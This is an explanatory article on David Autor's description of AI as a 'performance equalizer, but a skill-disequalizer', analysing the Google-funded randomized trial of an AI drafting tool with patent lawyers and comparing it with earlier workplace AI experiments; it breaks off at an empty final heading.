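# David Autor's claim that AI is a "skill-disequalizer" for young workers

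## What Autor said and what he meant by it

In October 2026 David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described artificial intelligence as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He was summing up a three-month experiment in which he and six Google employees gave an AI writing tool to some patent lawyers and withheld it from others. Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts, and the less experienced ones improved the most. When everyone then had to work without it, only the experienced lawyers showed any benefit, on average, from having used it.

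Autor used the phrase "skill-disequalizer" in written answers to the business magazine Fortune, so he had time to choose it. The magazine published them on October 10 in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, an article by its business editor (Lichtenberg, 2026). Just before the phrase, Autor said that the results "challenge the idea of AI being an automatic skill equalizer". By "automatic", he meant that AI would even out people's abilities simply because they use it. He denied this, which leaves open that AI might do so under the right conditions.

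### Performance and skill

Autor's sentence depends on the distinction between assisted performance, which is the quality of the work a person produces with the AI tool, and unaided skill, which is what that person can do without it. Children who do long division with calculators will give much the same answers, so a teacher who wants to know which of them can divide has to take the calculators away first. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, likewise points out that an assisted office task measures what a worker and a tool can produce together.

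A performance equalizer is a tool that narrows the gap in assisted performance between novices and experts, usually because it helps the novices more. A skill-disequalizer is a tool whose use widens the gap in their unaided skill. One tool can be both. In an invented example, a novice and an expert each live through the same three months twice, once with an AI tool and once without, and somebody scores their work out of 100 at the end.

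| | Never had the tool | Used the tool, scored with it | Used the tool, scored without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Expert | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| Gap | 20 | 10 | 26 |

The gap between the two people falls from 20 points to 10 when they use the tool. If they then work without it, the gap is 26 points, wider than if neither had ever used it.

The novice in the table has lost nothing; the skill gap grew because the expert improved more. Autor's sentence does not say that AI makes beginners worse at their jobs, which would be a different and stronger claim, although the word "disequalizer" can easily suggest it. "No gain" means no gain over a similar person who spent the same period working without AI. The novice can still have learned during the three months. Someone who would have scored 45 in the first week and now scores 50 has learned something, with or without AI.

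One novice is also a poor representative of a group. In *Does better work always mean better workers?*, an October 7 Google Research blog post, Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko described the junior lawyers' unaided scores as "splitting into more strong scores and more low scores". An average gain of zero can therefore mean that using the tool improved some juniors' unaided work and worsened that of others.

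Much of AI's earlier reputation as a leveler rests on studies of how people perform while using it. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the patent study, notes that experiments in writing, customer support and software repeatedly found the largest improvements among the least experienced, and that most measured only what people produced with AI. Such experiments could show that AI equalized performance, but not how it affected skill, which they didn't measure.

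### Some terms from the trial

Autor's evidence comes from a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool (the treatment group) and who goes without it (the control group). Lawyers who volunteer for a new AI tool might be keener or more able than lawyers who avoid it, so comparing users with non-users would mix up those differences with the tool's effect. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

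Before the results were in, the researchers described both groups in a public registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). The control group would keep to "their traditional process without AI assistance", while the treatment group would have the tool both for the test tasks and in daily work. The researchers also planned to examine how quickly and how much lawyers "at various levels of expertise" acquired skill, so they did not add that question after seeing the results.

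The trial's effects are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely a set of scores spreads around its average. On an exam with an average of 60, an SD of 10 and the usual bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of candidates score between 50 and 70, and an improvement of 0.38 SD equals 3.8 marks. The quality of AI-assisted drafts improved by 0.38 SD after 90 days, which Nordqvist warns against misreading as 38 percent. Park repeats a conversion from the Google blog post, in which the improvement after ten days, 0.34 SD, corresponds to a rise of about 10 percentile points in the ranking of the control group's scores.

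*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the trial. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit research organization in the United States, issued it in September as a working paper. Economists use working papers to share results before journal publication. NBER working papers circulate for discussion and comment and have not been peer-reviewed, according to the organization's standard notice (printed, for instance, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025).

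### The reason Autor gave

Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was a skill-disequalizer "in that only practitioners who already had foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. A mental model here is an expert's internal picture of how a task works, which the expert uses to judge whether work is sound.

In patent law, for example, the central part of a patent is its claims, the sentences that define what it protects. Patent lawyers use the term "patent profanity" for words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow that protection. Suppose an AI tool suggests a smooth sentence about "an essential component" of a device. An experienced lawyer who can foresee how a court or a competitor will read the sentence strikes the word, and this practice in judgment may make the lawyer a little more alert to the next one. A newcomer who can't foresee that reading keeps the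 sentence because it seems well written, and gets no such practice.

The explanation could work that way, but Autor's sentence names the precondition without spelling out the steps, and the trial supports the precondition less well than it supports the result. The researchers assigned the tool at random, but they could not randomize seniority, which they divided at seven years in practice. Lawyers on either side of that line presumably differ in their mental models, but also in the kind of work they do. The unaided test asked people to correct a flawed draft, which Park reports the researchers likened to the judgment work senior lawyers ordinarily do without AI. Perhaps the seniors spent their three months reviewing what the tool wrote, while the juniors spent theirs getting it to write. If so, the seniors got more practice at what the test measured, and a junior told to review in the same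 way might have improved too. Mental models are a sensible explanation of the pattern, and probably part of the truth, but the trial did not isolate their effect.

### Who Autor is

Autor heads MIT's economics department and has spent much of his career studying how technology and trade change what workers can earn. His best-known research, with the economists David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, is on the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that damaged American manufacturing communities. Lichtenberg recounts that wages and labor force participation stayed low for at least a decade in the places most exposed to it. In August 2026, TIME's *David Autor* (2026) placed him among the magazine's 100 most influential people in AI.

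He is also a visiting fellow at Google, and Google's representatives told Fortune that he did the patent research as part of that fellowship. Google built the tool, employed his six co-authors and paid the direct costs of the study. These ties could bias the research in Google's favor, but a company promoting a writing tool has little to gain from the word "skill-disequalizer".

Autor had earlier made one of the more hopeful cases for AI and work. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024), an essay for Noema magazine, presented AI as an opportunity to extend expertise to more workers. In an NBER paper, Autor listed the kinds of tasks he had in mind, which elite experts now largely keep to themselves: medical care, producing legal documents, software coding and university teaching. He called his thesis "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

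The 2026 phrase is mostly consistent with Autor's earlier argument, which was about the tasks people could perform with AI's support. The patent trial supports that argument. He had also limited it to workers "possessing complementary knowledge", a condition close to the "foundational mental models" of 2026. That condition may be demanding when the aim is to learn from AI as well as to produce with it. The trial's junior participants were practicing patent lawyers, and on average even they did not gain.

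Skill matters to Autor for economic as well as educational reasons. In *Expertise*, lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson compare crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions. They argue that expertise pays when it serves a goal with market value and few people have it. By that reasoning, a tool that lets nearly everyone write a decent draft would increase the supply of drafts but could make it harder to earn a living by writing them.

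### "Gen Z" and "young professionals"

Fortune's headline has Autor calling AI "a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer' for Gen Z workers", but only "skill-disequalizer" is his word. Lichtenberg opens the article with the promise that AI would let a 24-year-old produce work like a veteran's, then states that the study sorted lawyers by experience and that the researchers did not study Gen Z as a group. Fortune had also used the "Gen Z" label in May, when Fore (2026), in *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*, applied it to a warning by another MIT researcher, Andrew McAfee, about companies that automate their entry-level positions.

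Age and experience overlap but are not the same. Gen Z is usually defined as beginning with people born in 1997, who turned 29 in 2026. An American who goes straight through college and law school starts to practice at about 25, so nearly every Gen Z lawyer would count as junior in the trial. But a 33-year-old lawyer with six years in practice also counts as junior, and so does an engineer who retrained at 40. If Autor's explanation is right, that engineer has the same problem as a 26-year-old graduate, because the cause is inexperience, not youth.

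However, Autor did bring up age himself. Fortune also quotes him as saying, "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence." An illusion of competence is the mistaken belief that one has a skill because one's work looks good or came easily. The warning goes further than "skill-disequalizer" because it concerns what people believe about their own skills. If a junior lawyer's drafts improved but their unaided reviewing did not, scores from outside graders could show that difference but not whether the lawyer noticed it.

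Even without the generational label, people early in their careers have the most at stake. They are the least likely to have the mental models that Autor's explanation requires. They also see the largest improvement in their assisted work, so the gap between what they can produce with AI and what they can do alone grows fastest. A senior lawyer who learns nothing from an AI tool still has the skill she built before it arrived, whereas a beginner has to build that skill with the tool already available. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that the conditions in which people become experts could quietly disappear for an entire generation.

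*The AI Expertise Paradox*, an article in the policy journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites Autor with approval but makes a stronger claim. It says that the early-career professionals whose output benefits most from AI "may be the least prepared to lead their fields", and that the tools make novices "less likely to become experts". Autor's phrase does not imply this. In his trial, once AI was taken away, the juniors who had used it did about as well on average as the juniors who had never had it. They had fallen behind the seniors who used AI, but three months is too short to show which juniors will become experts.

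## How the patent-lawyer trial was run

A patent application consists mainly of a description and a set of claims. The description explains the invention in enough detail for a specialist to make it. The claims list, in numbered sentences, what other people may not make, use or sell without the patent owner's permission. The legal right extends only as far as the claims, so an inventor can describe an ingenious device over forty pages and still get little protection.

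### Why claims are hard to write

Suppose an inventor designs a travel mug with a lid that springs shut. A lawyer might claim "a mug comprising a body, a lid, and a metal spring that closes the lid". A competitor generally infringes a claim only if its product has every feature listed, so a competitor that uses a plastic spring may not infringe, although courts sometimes extend a claim to cover close equivalents. The lawyer could cover plastic springs by deleting "metal". Deleting the spring as well would leave only a mug with a lid, and the patent office should reject that claim because such mugs already exist. Broader wording protects more, but it is also more likely to describe something that already exists.

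Patent lawyers partly protect against this with dependent claims, which take an earlier claim and add a feature to it ("the mug of claim 1, in which a rubber seal lines the lid"). If claim 1 is too broad, the narrower claim can still be valid. To choose good dependent claims, a lawyer has to guess what competitors will build and which older inventions an examiner will find.

Nordqvist points out that a polished sentence in a patent can still get the technology wrong, or cover more or less than the inventor intended. A reviewer therefore has to check the substance, notice what is missing and foresee what each change will do. This makes patents a good subject for studying expertise and AI, since AI tools easily produce polished sentences. Patent lawyers also need years of supervised practice, and other specialists can grade their work without knowing who wrote it. According to Park, the researchers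 argue that earlier studies seldom combined months of AI use in real jobs with blind expert grading and a credible test of unaided skill.

Much of the supervised practice is redlining, which means marking corrections and comments on someone else's draft. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes legal training as an apprenticeship in which a junior drafts a memorandum, a senior marks it up extensively and the junior revises it. Seniors therefore mostly write redlines and juniors mostly learn from them, but both groups had to write them in the trial's unaided test.

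### The firms and the lawyers

Park reports that the researchers approached 24 intellectual-property law firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and that 11 took part. These firms put forward 156 lawyers, and the 133 who completed the introductory stage were randomized. One firm sent two groups, two months apart, so the analysis includes 12 groups. The lawyers earned their contracted hourly rate for the time they spent on the tests.

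Fewer than half of the invited firms joined, and those that did chose which lawyers to nominate, perhaps favoring those with spare time or an interest in AI. The participants may therefore not resemble American patent lawyers in general, let alone other professionals. This doesn't bias the comparison between users and non-users, because both groups came from the same pool.

The trial randomly assigned 90 lawyers to the treatment group and 43 to the control group. In his registry entry, Autor attributes this two-to-one ratio to recruiting constraints and "Google product user acquisition goals", so Google also hoped the trial would bring its tool new users. The uneven split makes the margin of error for comparing the groups about 7 percent wider than an even split of the same 133 lawyers would.

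Within each firm, the researchers randomized access to the tool separately above and below the firm's median experience, which spread it evenly across experience levels. In their analysis, however, they divided juniors from seniors at seven years in practice, a convention that Google's in-house lawyers recommended. At a firm with mostly experienced lawyers, someone with nine years in practice could be in the less experienced half and still count as senior. Assignment was still random on each side of the seven-year line, but the researchers didn't enforce an even balance there.

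The public registration refers only to "junior and expert patent associates" and doesn't mention seven years. Researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the most striking result. There is no sign that Autor's team did this, and an industry convention is a natural choice. Still, the contrast between juniors and seniors would be more convincing if it also held with cutoffs of six and eight years.

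### The tool

The treatment group used InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google Labs, Google's unit for experimental products. According to Park, a lawyer could select a passage and tell InFlow how to rewrite it, or have it insert text that fitted the surrounding document. A chat function gave feedback from the viewpoint of an editor, an expert or a reader. Another, Critique, searched the document for inconsistencies using rules the user had set.

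InFlow could therefore do some of the reviewing as well as some of the writing. A lawyer who ran Critique on every draft for three months might have learned what to look for from the problems it caught, or she might have stopped looking for problems herself. Either could affect how well she redlined without it.

Google updated InFlow several times during the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026. One change was to switch the default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawyers who started later therefore used a somewhat different version. Google never sold InFlow as a separate product and instead built its functions into other AI tools, including Gemini Notebook.

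Both groups could take training in AI basics and in writing prompts (the instructions a user gives to an AI model). The treatment group also received guidance on InFlow and a library of prompts for patent drafting. The trial measured the combined effect of the software, guidance and prompt library, so a lawyer who got only the software might have gained less.

For three months, the control group worked with its usual legal software, and the researchers gave it no generative AI writing tool. After that, its members could use InFlow too. The registration barred them from using AI only "when performing experimental tasks", so some may have used other AI products in their daily work. If they did, the two groups' experience differed less than the researchers intended, and any effect on skill would be harder to detect. The treatment group's experience must have varied too, because the researchers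 randomized access to InFlow but let the lawyers decide how much to use it.

### The three tests

The lawyers did their ordinary work for about three months and took tests near the beginning and at the end. The researchers scheduled the tests for day 10 and day 90, but because of holidays and delays in reaching people, the lawyers started them on day 13 and day 102 on average.

| Test | Who could use AI | Time limit | Control group, completed (of 43) | Treatment group, completed (of 90) |
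|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Treatment group only | 2 hours | 35 | 70 |
| Drafting, day 90 | Treatment group only | 4 hours, shared with redlining | 31 | 67 |
| Redlining, day 90 | Nobody | 4 hours, shared with drafting | 29 | 62 |

For each drafting test, the lawyers received notes and drawings for a fictional invention. They wrote five to seven dependent claims and a detailed description, in no more than 1,000 words. Park notes that the researchers took the inventions from material outside the AI model's training data, so InFlow could not just reproduce a patent it had been trained on. The second test used a different and harder invention, so a group's raw scores on the two tests can't show whether it improved. Only the difference between the groups on the same test is informative.

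For the redlining test, every lawyer received a fictional patent draft that was written by AI and had many errors of substance and style. They corrected its title, field, background, summary and claims, and added five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers modeled the task on how patent lawyers check one another's documents for needlessly narrow wording and for overstatements that could defeat a patent in court.

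Redlining was the only task the treatment group did without AI. These lawyers did not draft claims from scratch without it, so the trial can't show whether three months with InFlow made them better or worse at drafting. Autor's evidence about underlying skill is therefore about skill at reviewing. A junior lawyer might well remain able to spot a bad claim while becoming less fluent at writing a good one, or the reverse.

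The last two tests shared a single four-hour period, which is a possible weakness. If InFlow helped lawyers finish the draft sooner, they had more time and energy left for the redlining, and might have scored better on it without learning anything in the previous three months. Under the registration, participants were to report the time they spent on each part, which would show whether the AI users had this advantage. They were also to have a week in which to fit the four hours, which suggests that they worked unsupervised at their own desks. If so, the ban on AI depended on their honesty.

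Of the 133 lawyers who started, 91 completed the redlining. Completion rates were similar, at 67 percent in the control group and 69 percent in the treatment group, so the tool probably had little effect on how many lawyers finished. Different kinds of people may still have left each group. Only 24 of the 91 were juniors, and seven of those were in the control group, so a few departures could have changed the junior comparison considerably.

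### How the attorneys graded the work

Six attorneys from a separate intellectual-property firm graded the tests, with two chosen at random to read each submission. If each completed test counts as one submission, they did 588 readings, or about 98 each. The graders did not know which lawyers had InFlow, though they may sometimes have guessed on the drafting tests, since AI-written prose can be recognizable. The lawyers' corrections on the redlining test gave no such clue, because nobody was allowed to use AI for it.

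The attorneys gave each submission a mark from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which the researchers had drawn up with Google's in-house lawyers:

- enforceability, meaning whether the owner could assert the patent in court
- technical accuracy
- strategic ambiguity, meaning claims that are broad and flexible without becoming too vague
- completeness, including whether the parts agree with one another
- clarity

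A good patent drafter uses strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving the right amount of room in a claim's wording. Wording that is too exact lets competitors design around the patent. But the US patent office reads a claim as broadly as its words reasonably allow, so loose wording can cover older inventions and lead to a rejection.

Judging whether a patent is enforceable partly involves prediction. *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems that draft patents, cautions that an initial application can't establish a patent's long-term value, which depends on what the examiner finds, which claims the patent office allows and how any lawsuits turn out. The attorneys in Autor's trial could judge whether a claim looked strong, as experienced lawyers routinely do, but no court has tested these fictional patents.

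Two attorneys who marked the same submission often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. *PatRe* (2026) found correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 when three doctoral students of intellectual property graded AI-written patent-office letters and replies to them. In *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026), a patent attorney and a practitioner in training reached 0.65 to 0.79 on weighted kappa, a related measure that corrects for chance agreement.

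Autor's graders thus seem to have agreed somewhat less than usual, though the comparison is rough. The texts in *PatRe* came from seven AI models and may have varied more in quality than the work of practicing lawyers, and graders agree more easily when quality varies widely. By these figures, differences in quality are only moderately clear even to specialists, although their clarity was one of the researchers' reasons for choosing patents.

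Averaging two marks reduces the problem. Each mark can be thought of as the submission's true quality plus the grader's personal error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation *r* between two graders equals the share of the variation in marks that comes from true quality. An average of two marks keeps all the variation in quality but only half of the variation due to error, so the share that comes from quality rises to

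2*r* / (1 + *r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. A correlation of 0.47 gives 0.94 / 1.47, or 0.64, and a correlation of 0.59 gives 0.74. Between 64 and 74 percent of the variation in the averaged marks would then reflect quality, and the rest would be noise. With a third grader, the range would have been 73 to 81 percent.

The noise affects both groups alike, but it spreads out the scores, which makes effects look smaller when they are given in standard deviations. A true improvement of 0.50 SD would appear as 0.40 to 0.43 SD. The formula also covers only the graders' disagreement about a given document. If a good lawyer redlines carelessly one afternoon, both graders will rightly give the result a low mark, and with one redlining test per person, there is no second score to offset it.

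The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grade every submission, but used its scores only as a supplementary measure. That was sensible, since its grades might be biased toward drafts that a Google model had helped write.

### What the researchers had planned

Autor submitted the trial's registration on May 12, 2025, three days after the start date listed in it. No test results could have come in by then, so the plan still preceded the data. The trial was smaller and simpler than planned.

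The registration allowed for up to 350 lawyers, so the researchers stayed within it by randomizing 133, but the smaller sample made the results less precise. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so they are about 1.6 times as wide with 133 lawyers as with 350. The researchers left blank the registration field for the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect, so the registration doesn't show how many lawyers they thought they needed.

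The lawyers were to complete two rounds of tasks, one soon after onboarding and another three months later. In each round, they would write a draft and then critique and redline two sample patents. Park, however, lists only one redlining test, at day 90, and describes no redlining score from before the lawyers received the tool.

Without a starting score, the trial can't show how much any lawyer's reviewing improved or declined. It can only compare the final scores of people who had InFlow with those of people who did not. Randomization makes that comparison fair on average, but with groups as small as the juniors', one side may have started stronger by luck, and an earlier score would have let the researchers correct for it. The first drafting test can't serve as that earlier score because the treatment group already had AI. Even the planned first round of redlining would have come shortly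 after the lawyers got the tool, though ten days is probably too little time to learn much.

The registered plan is also unclear about whether the final redlining test would bar AI for everyone, which is the point that matters most to Autor's claim. It describes lawyers who draft and critique "both with and without AI assistance". This could mean that everyone would do some redlining unaided, or only that one group would have AI and the other would not.

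The researchers also planned to study real patents. They would collect at least five patents from each firm from before it adopted the tool, then compare them with new drafts written during the study. Google's internal patent counsel would grade the drafts on the same five criteria, without knowing who had used AI. In his account of the findings, Nordqvist reports results only for the set tasks. Results for real filings would help show whether better drafts under a two-hour limit also mean better patents in practice, when a lawyer has more time and can call the inventor with questions.

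The registration also included plans for recurring surveys in which lawyers would assess their own skill. Comparing their answers with the redlining scores could show directly whether the juniors who used InFlow overestimated their improvement.

### Google's part in the study

Google paid for the trial, conducted it and employed Autor's six co-authors (Tanya Rodchenko, Josh Martin, Zanna Iscenko, Scott Strand, David Pearl and Melissa Ferere), according to the paper's disclosures as Lichtenberg reports them. Google's lawyers also helped write the grading criteria and suggested the line between junior and senior, and Google was a client of the participating firms.

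The lawyers knew whether they had the tool, and some who had it may have tried harder to please an important customer. The outside graders were the main protection against bias from the company, and a good one, but they could not correct for differences in effort, which would affect the quality of the work.

Google's representatives described the paper to Fortune as independent research. According to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, the program behind Autor's fellowship invites experts to do original research and connects economists with Google teams. Autor may have had complete freedom in interpreting the results, but calling the study "independent" is generous, because Google ran it, paid for it, staffed it and built the tool being studied.

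According to the paper, MIT's human-subjects committee, which oversees research on people, also determined that MIT was "not engaged" in the research. Under American rules, an institution is generally engaged when its staff deal with participants for a study or obtain information that identifies them. The finding therefore suggests that Google's staff recruited the lawyers and collected the data, and that Autor worked with records that did not identify them. The committee did not consider the trial MIT's to oversee, which is different from reviewing and approving it. In the registry entry, the fields for an ethics board's name, approval date and approval number are blank. This is of little concern because a writing tool poses little danger to a patent lawyer.

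## With the tool: how AI narrows the gap in output

The lawyers with InFlow scored 0.34 SD higher than the control group in the first drafting test and 0.38 SD higher in the second. According to Park, the juniors improved more than the seniors. Autor and Rodchenko wrote in their Google Research post that AI "lifts work quality across the board", so the seniors' drafts improved too. These scores are the trial's evidence for the first half of Autor's phrase, that AI is a performance equalizer.

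### How large the improvement was

The researchers rescaled the marks so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. The value of 0.38 SD on the original scale of 1 to 5 therefore depends on how much the control group's marks varied. If their SD was 0.7 of a mark, the AI users' average would be about 0.27 of a mark higher, or 1.3 points higher on the five criteria's total out of 25. That is roughly equivalent to going from a 3 to a 4 on one criterion, such as completeness, and staying about the same on the others.

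With an effect of 0.38 SD and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen draft written with InFlow would be better than a randomly chosen draft written without it about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the tool made no difference. Plenty of lawyers without the tool still wrote better drafts than lawyers with it. Correcting for the graders' disagreements would raise the effect to between 0.44 and 0.48 SD.

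The estimate is also rough. Fewer than 100 lawyers took the second drafting test, so a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.4 SD. Adjusting for differences among firms and graders can reduce the margin, but the true effect could easily be 50% smaller or larger than 0.38. The first test gave nearly the same result, which is somewhat reassuring, although mostly the same people took both.

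The larger gain for juniors is even less certain. Only about a quarter of the lawyers who finished the trial were juniors, so the average mostly reflects the seniors. If the juniors gained 0.60 SD, for example, a gain of about 0.30 SD among the seniors would produce the average of 0.38. Because the trial included so few juniors, the claim that AI equalizes performance depends more on earlier, larger experiments than on this one.

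The advantage hardly grew between the two tests. If it had come mainly from months of practice with InFlow, it should have been much larger on the second test. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests differed in difficulty and Google kept updating the tool, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the tool itself and appeared almost immediately.

### Why beginners gain more

Suppose a junior and a senior lawyer each receive an inventor's notes on a folding ladder. The senior knows that every feature in the claims also has to appear in the description. She calls the hinge a "hinge" throughout, because a reader might think a "joint" was a different part. She writes "in some embodiments" before an example, so that nobody reads the example as a requirement. She has done this hundreds of times and hardly has to think about it.

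The junior has to look these things up, or forgets them. An AI tool can put the sections in the usual order, supply the customary phrases and point out that the draft has started calling the hinge a joint. The tool mostly saves the senior some typing, but it gives the junior's draft something it would otherwise lack.

A simplified example with invented scores shows how the gap narrows. Each part of the draft gets a score out of 10, and each lawyer uses either their own version of that part or the tool's, whichever is better.

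| Part of the draft | Junior alone | Senior alone | Tool alone | Junior with tool | Senior with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Wording | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Consistency | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of claims | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 31 |

The junior gains 11 points and the senior gains 1, so the gap between them falls from 16 points to 6. Most of the remaining gap is in the choice of claims, where the tool is weak and the senior is strong. In practice, the senior would probably gain more than one point in a two-hour test, because she could use the time she saves on routine wording to work on the claims.

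The example assumes that both lawyers can tell which version is better. If the senior accepted everything the tool wrote, her score would fall from 30 to 25, and the two lawyers would be equal only because her work had got worse. The junior loses nothing in this example by accepting everything, but he would if the tool were worse than he is at part of the job.

The patent trial did not test this explanation directly. The grading scale might also explain part of the pattern, since a senior whose unaided draft already earns mostly 4s and 5s has little room to improve.

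### Earlier experiments

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, ran one of the first large experiments of this kind. For *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each person did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, Noy and Zhang gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent.

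Everyone did the first task without AI, so Noy and Zhang had the starting scores that the patent trial lacks. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of about 0.49. Among those offered ChatGPT, the correlation was only about 0.25, so writing ability still mattered, but much less. One reason is that about two thirds of the ChatGPT users said they had submitted its first answer without editing it, so much of what the graders scored in that group was ChatGPT's writing.

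The next experiment used longer tasks and people with more specialized training. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first appeared in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants first did a task unaided as a baseline. One group then developed a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a launch plan. Consultants with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, completed 12.2 percent more steps than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of more than 40 percent higher quality.

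Consultants with below-average baseline scores improved by 43 percent and those with above-average scores by 17 percent. These percentages make the equalizing look stronger than it was, because the weaker consultants started from a lower base. For example, a consultant who goes from 4 points to 5.7 has improved by 43 percent, and one who goes from 6 to 7 has improved by 17 percent. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1.3, but the better consultant is still well ahead.

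An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble also compared AI with a human colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues had 776 employees develop product ideas for their own business units in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave half of the individuals and half of the pairs an AI assistant. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD above individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 SD above them, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 SD above them.

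On average, an AI assistant improved a person's work at least as much as a colleague did, and adding a colleague made almost no difference once the person had AI. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. AI also narrowed a difference between specialties. Without it, the researchers tended to propose technical solutions and the commercial staff commercial ones, but with it both groups' proposals were more balanced. Employees who seldom worked on new products did poorly on their own, but with AI they did about as well as teams that included someone experienced in product development.

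The effect in the patent trial is nearly the same size as the one at Procter & Gamble. This makes it only slightly more believable, because the tasks and grading scales were so different. The pattern is similar in customer service, where Brookings cites a 34 percent gain for novices and very little gain for the most experienced agents.

The evidence from law was weaker before the patent trial. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved "only slightly and inconsistently". Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most. The patent lawyers may have improved more because the AI models were newer, because their tool was made for writing long documents, or because patents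 have a more standard form than most legal analysis.

### Where the gap stays open or widens

The consultants' experiment had a second task, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. A different set of consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the best growth prospects, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone pointed to one answer, but details in the interviews changed it. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with GPT-4.

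This is the "jagged frontier" of the title. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of the line between what an AI model does well and what it does badly, and a person can't tell from the task which side it is on. In the ladder example, this is like taking the tool's version of a part the consultants would have done better themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably solve this problem. But the same thing can happen with any task that a model gets wrong and its user would have got right.

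Experience can also matter more when an AI system carries out a job instead of suggesting text. *Who the Agent Rewards*, an unsigned online guide, argues that the best predictor of who benefits is whether a tool makes recommendations or takes actions that the user then has to check. It cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on about 235,000 people who used AI agents for coding. Novices' sessions had a verified success rate of 15 percent, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people of intermediate skill or above. Anthropic judged expertise by how people worked in each session, not by their job titles. Skilled people still did better with the same tool, but the figures don't show whether the tool widened the gap, because they include no comparison with people who coded without it. The novices might have managed almost nothing on their own.

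*Equalizing or Polarizing? Generative AI and Research Productivity in Economics* (2026), by Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang, examines how gaps between academic economists changed. It uses NBER publication records, signs of AI-assisted writing in papers and a survey of 227 economists. EconoTimes reported in October 2026, in *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, that greater exposure to AI went with a narrower gap in output between economists who have research assistants and those who don't, but with a wider one between seniors and juniors.

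The narrower gap fits the explanation from patent drafting. Research assistants clean data, write code and check references, so an economist who has none gains the most from a tool that does these things. The amount of AI use doesn't easily explain the wider gap, because the junior economists used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents. Jiang and Wang conclude that the senior economists got more out of using it. In their model, AI makes research easier to carry out, which raises the value of accumulated expertise. A senior economist with ten good ideas and time for three can now pursue more of them, while a beginner who is still looking for a good idea gains less from faster coding.

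However, Jiang and Wang did not assign AI at random, and other things changed for economists after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to EconoTimes, they also found only weak evidence of an average effect on the number of working papers. Their results are a reason to doubt that AI always helps juniors most, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments are.

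The two kinds of study also measure different things. In an experiment, the researchers give everyone the same task. The consultants didn't have to decide whether a new shoe was worth inventing, and the patent lawyers didn't have to find a client. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger argues that AI may benefit senior and more skilled workers more overall, even though experiments find the opposite "within a fixed task". He cites his own work with Hosseini, in which the predicted productivity gains from AI were larger for occupations that require more expertise. Those predictions are about whole occupations, and Lichtinger calls them suggestive. But his point about fixed tasks is a good one, because deciding what to work on is a large part of many senior jobs and the experiments leave it out.

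### What assisted work hides about the worker

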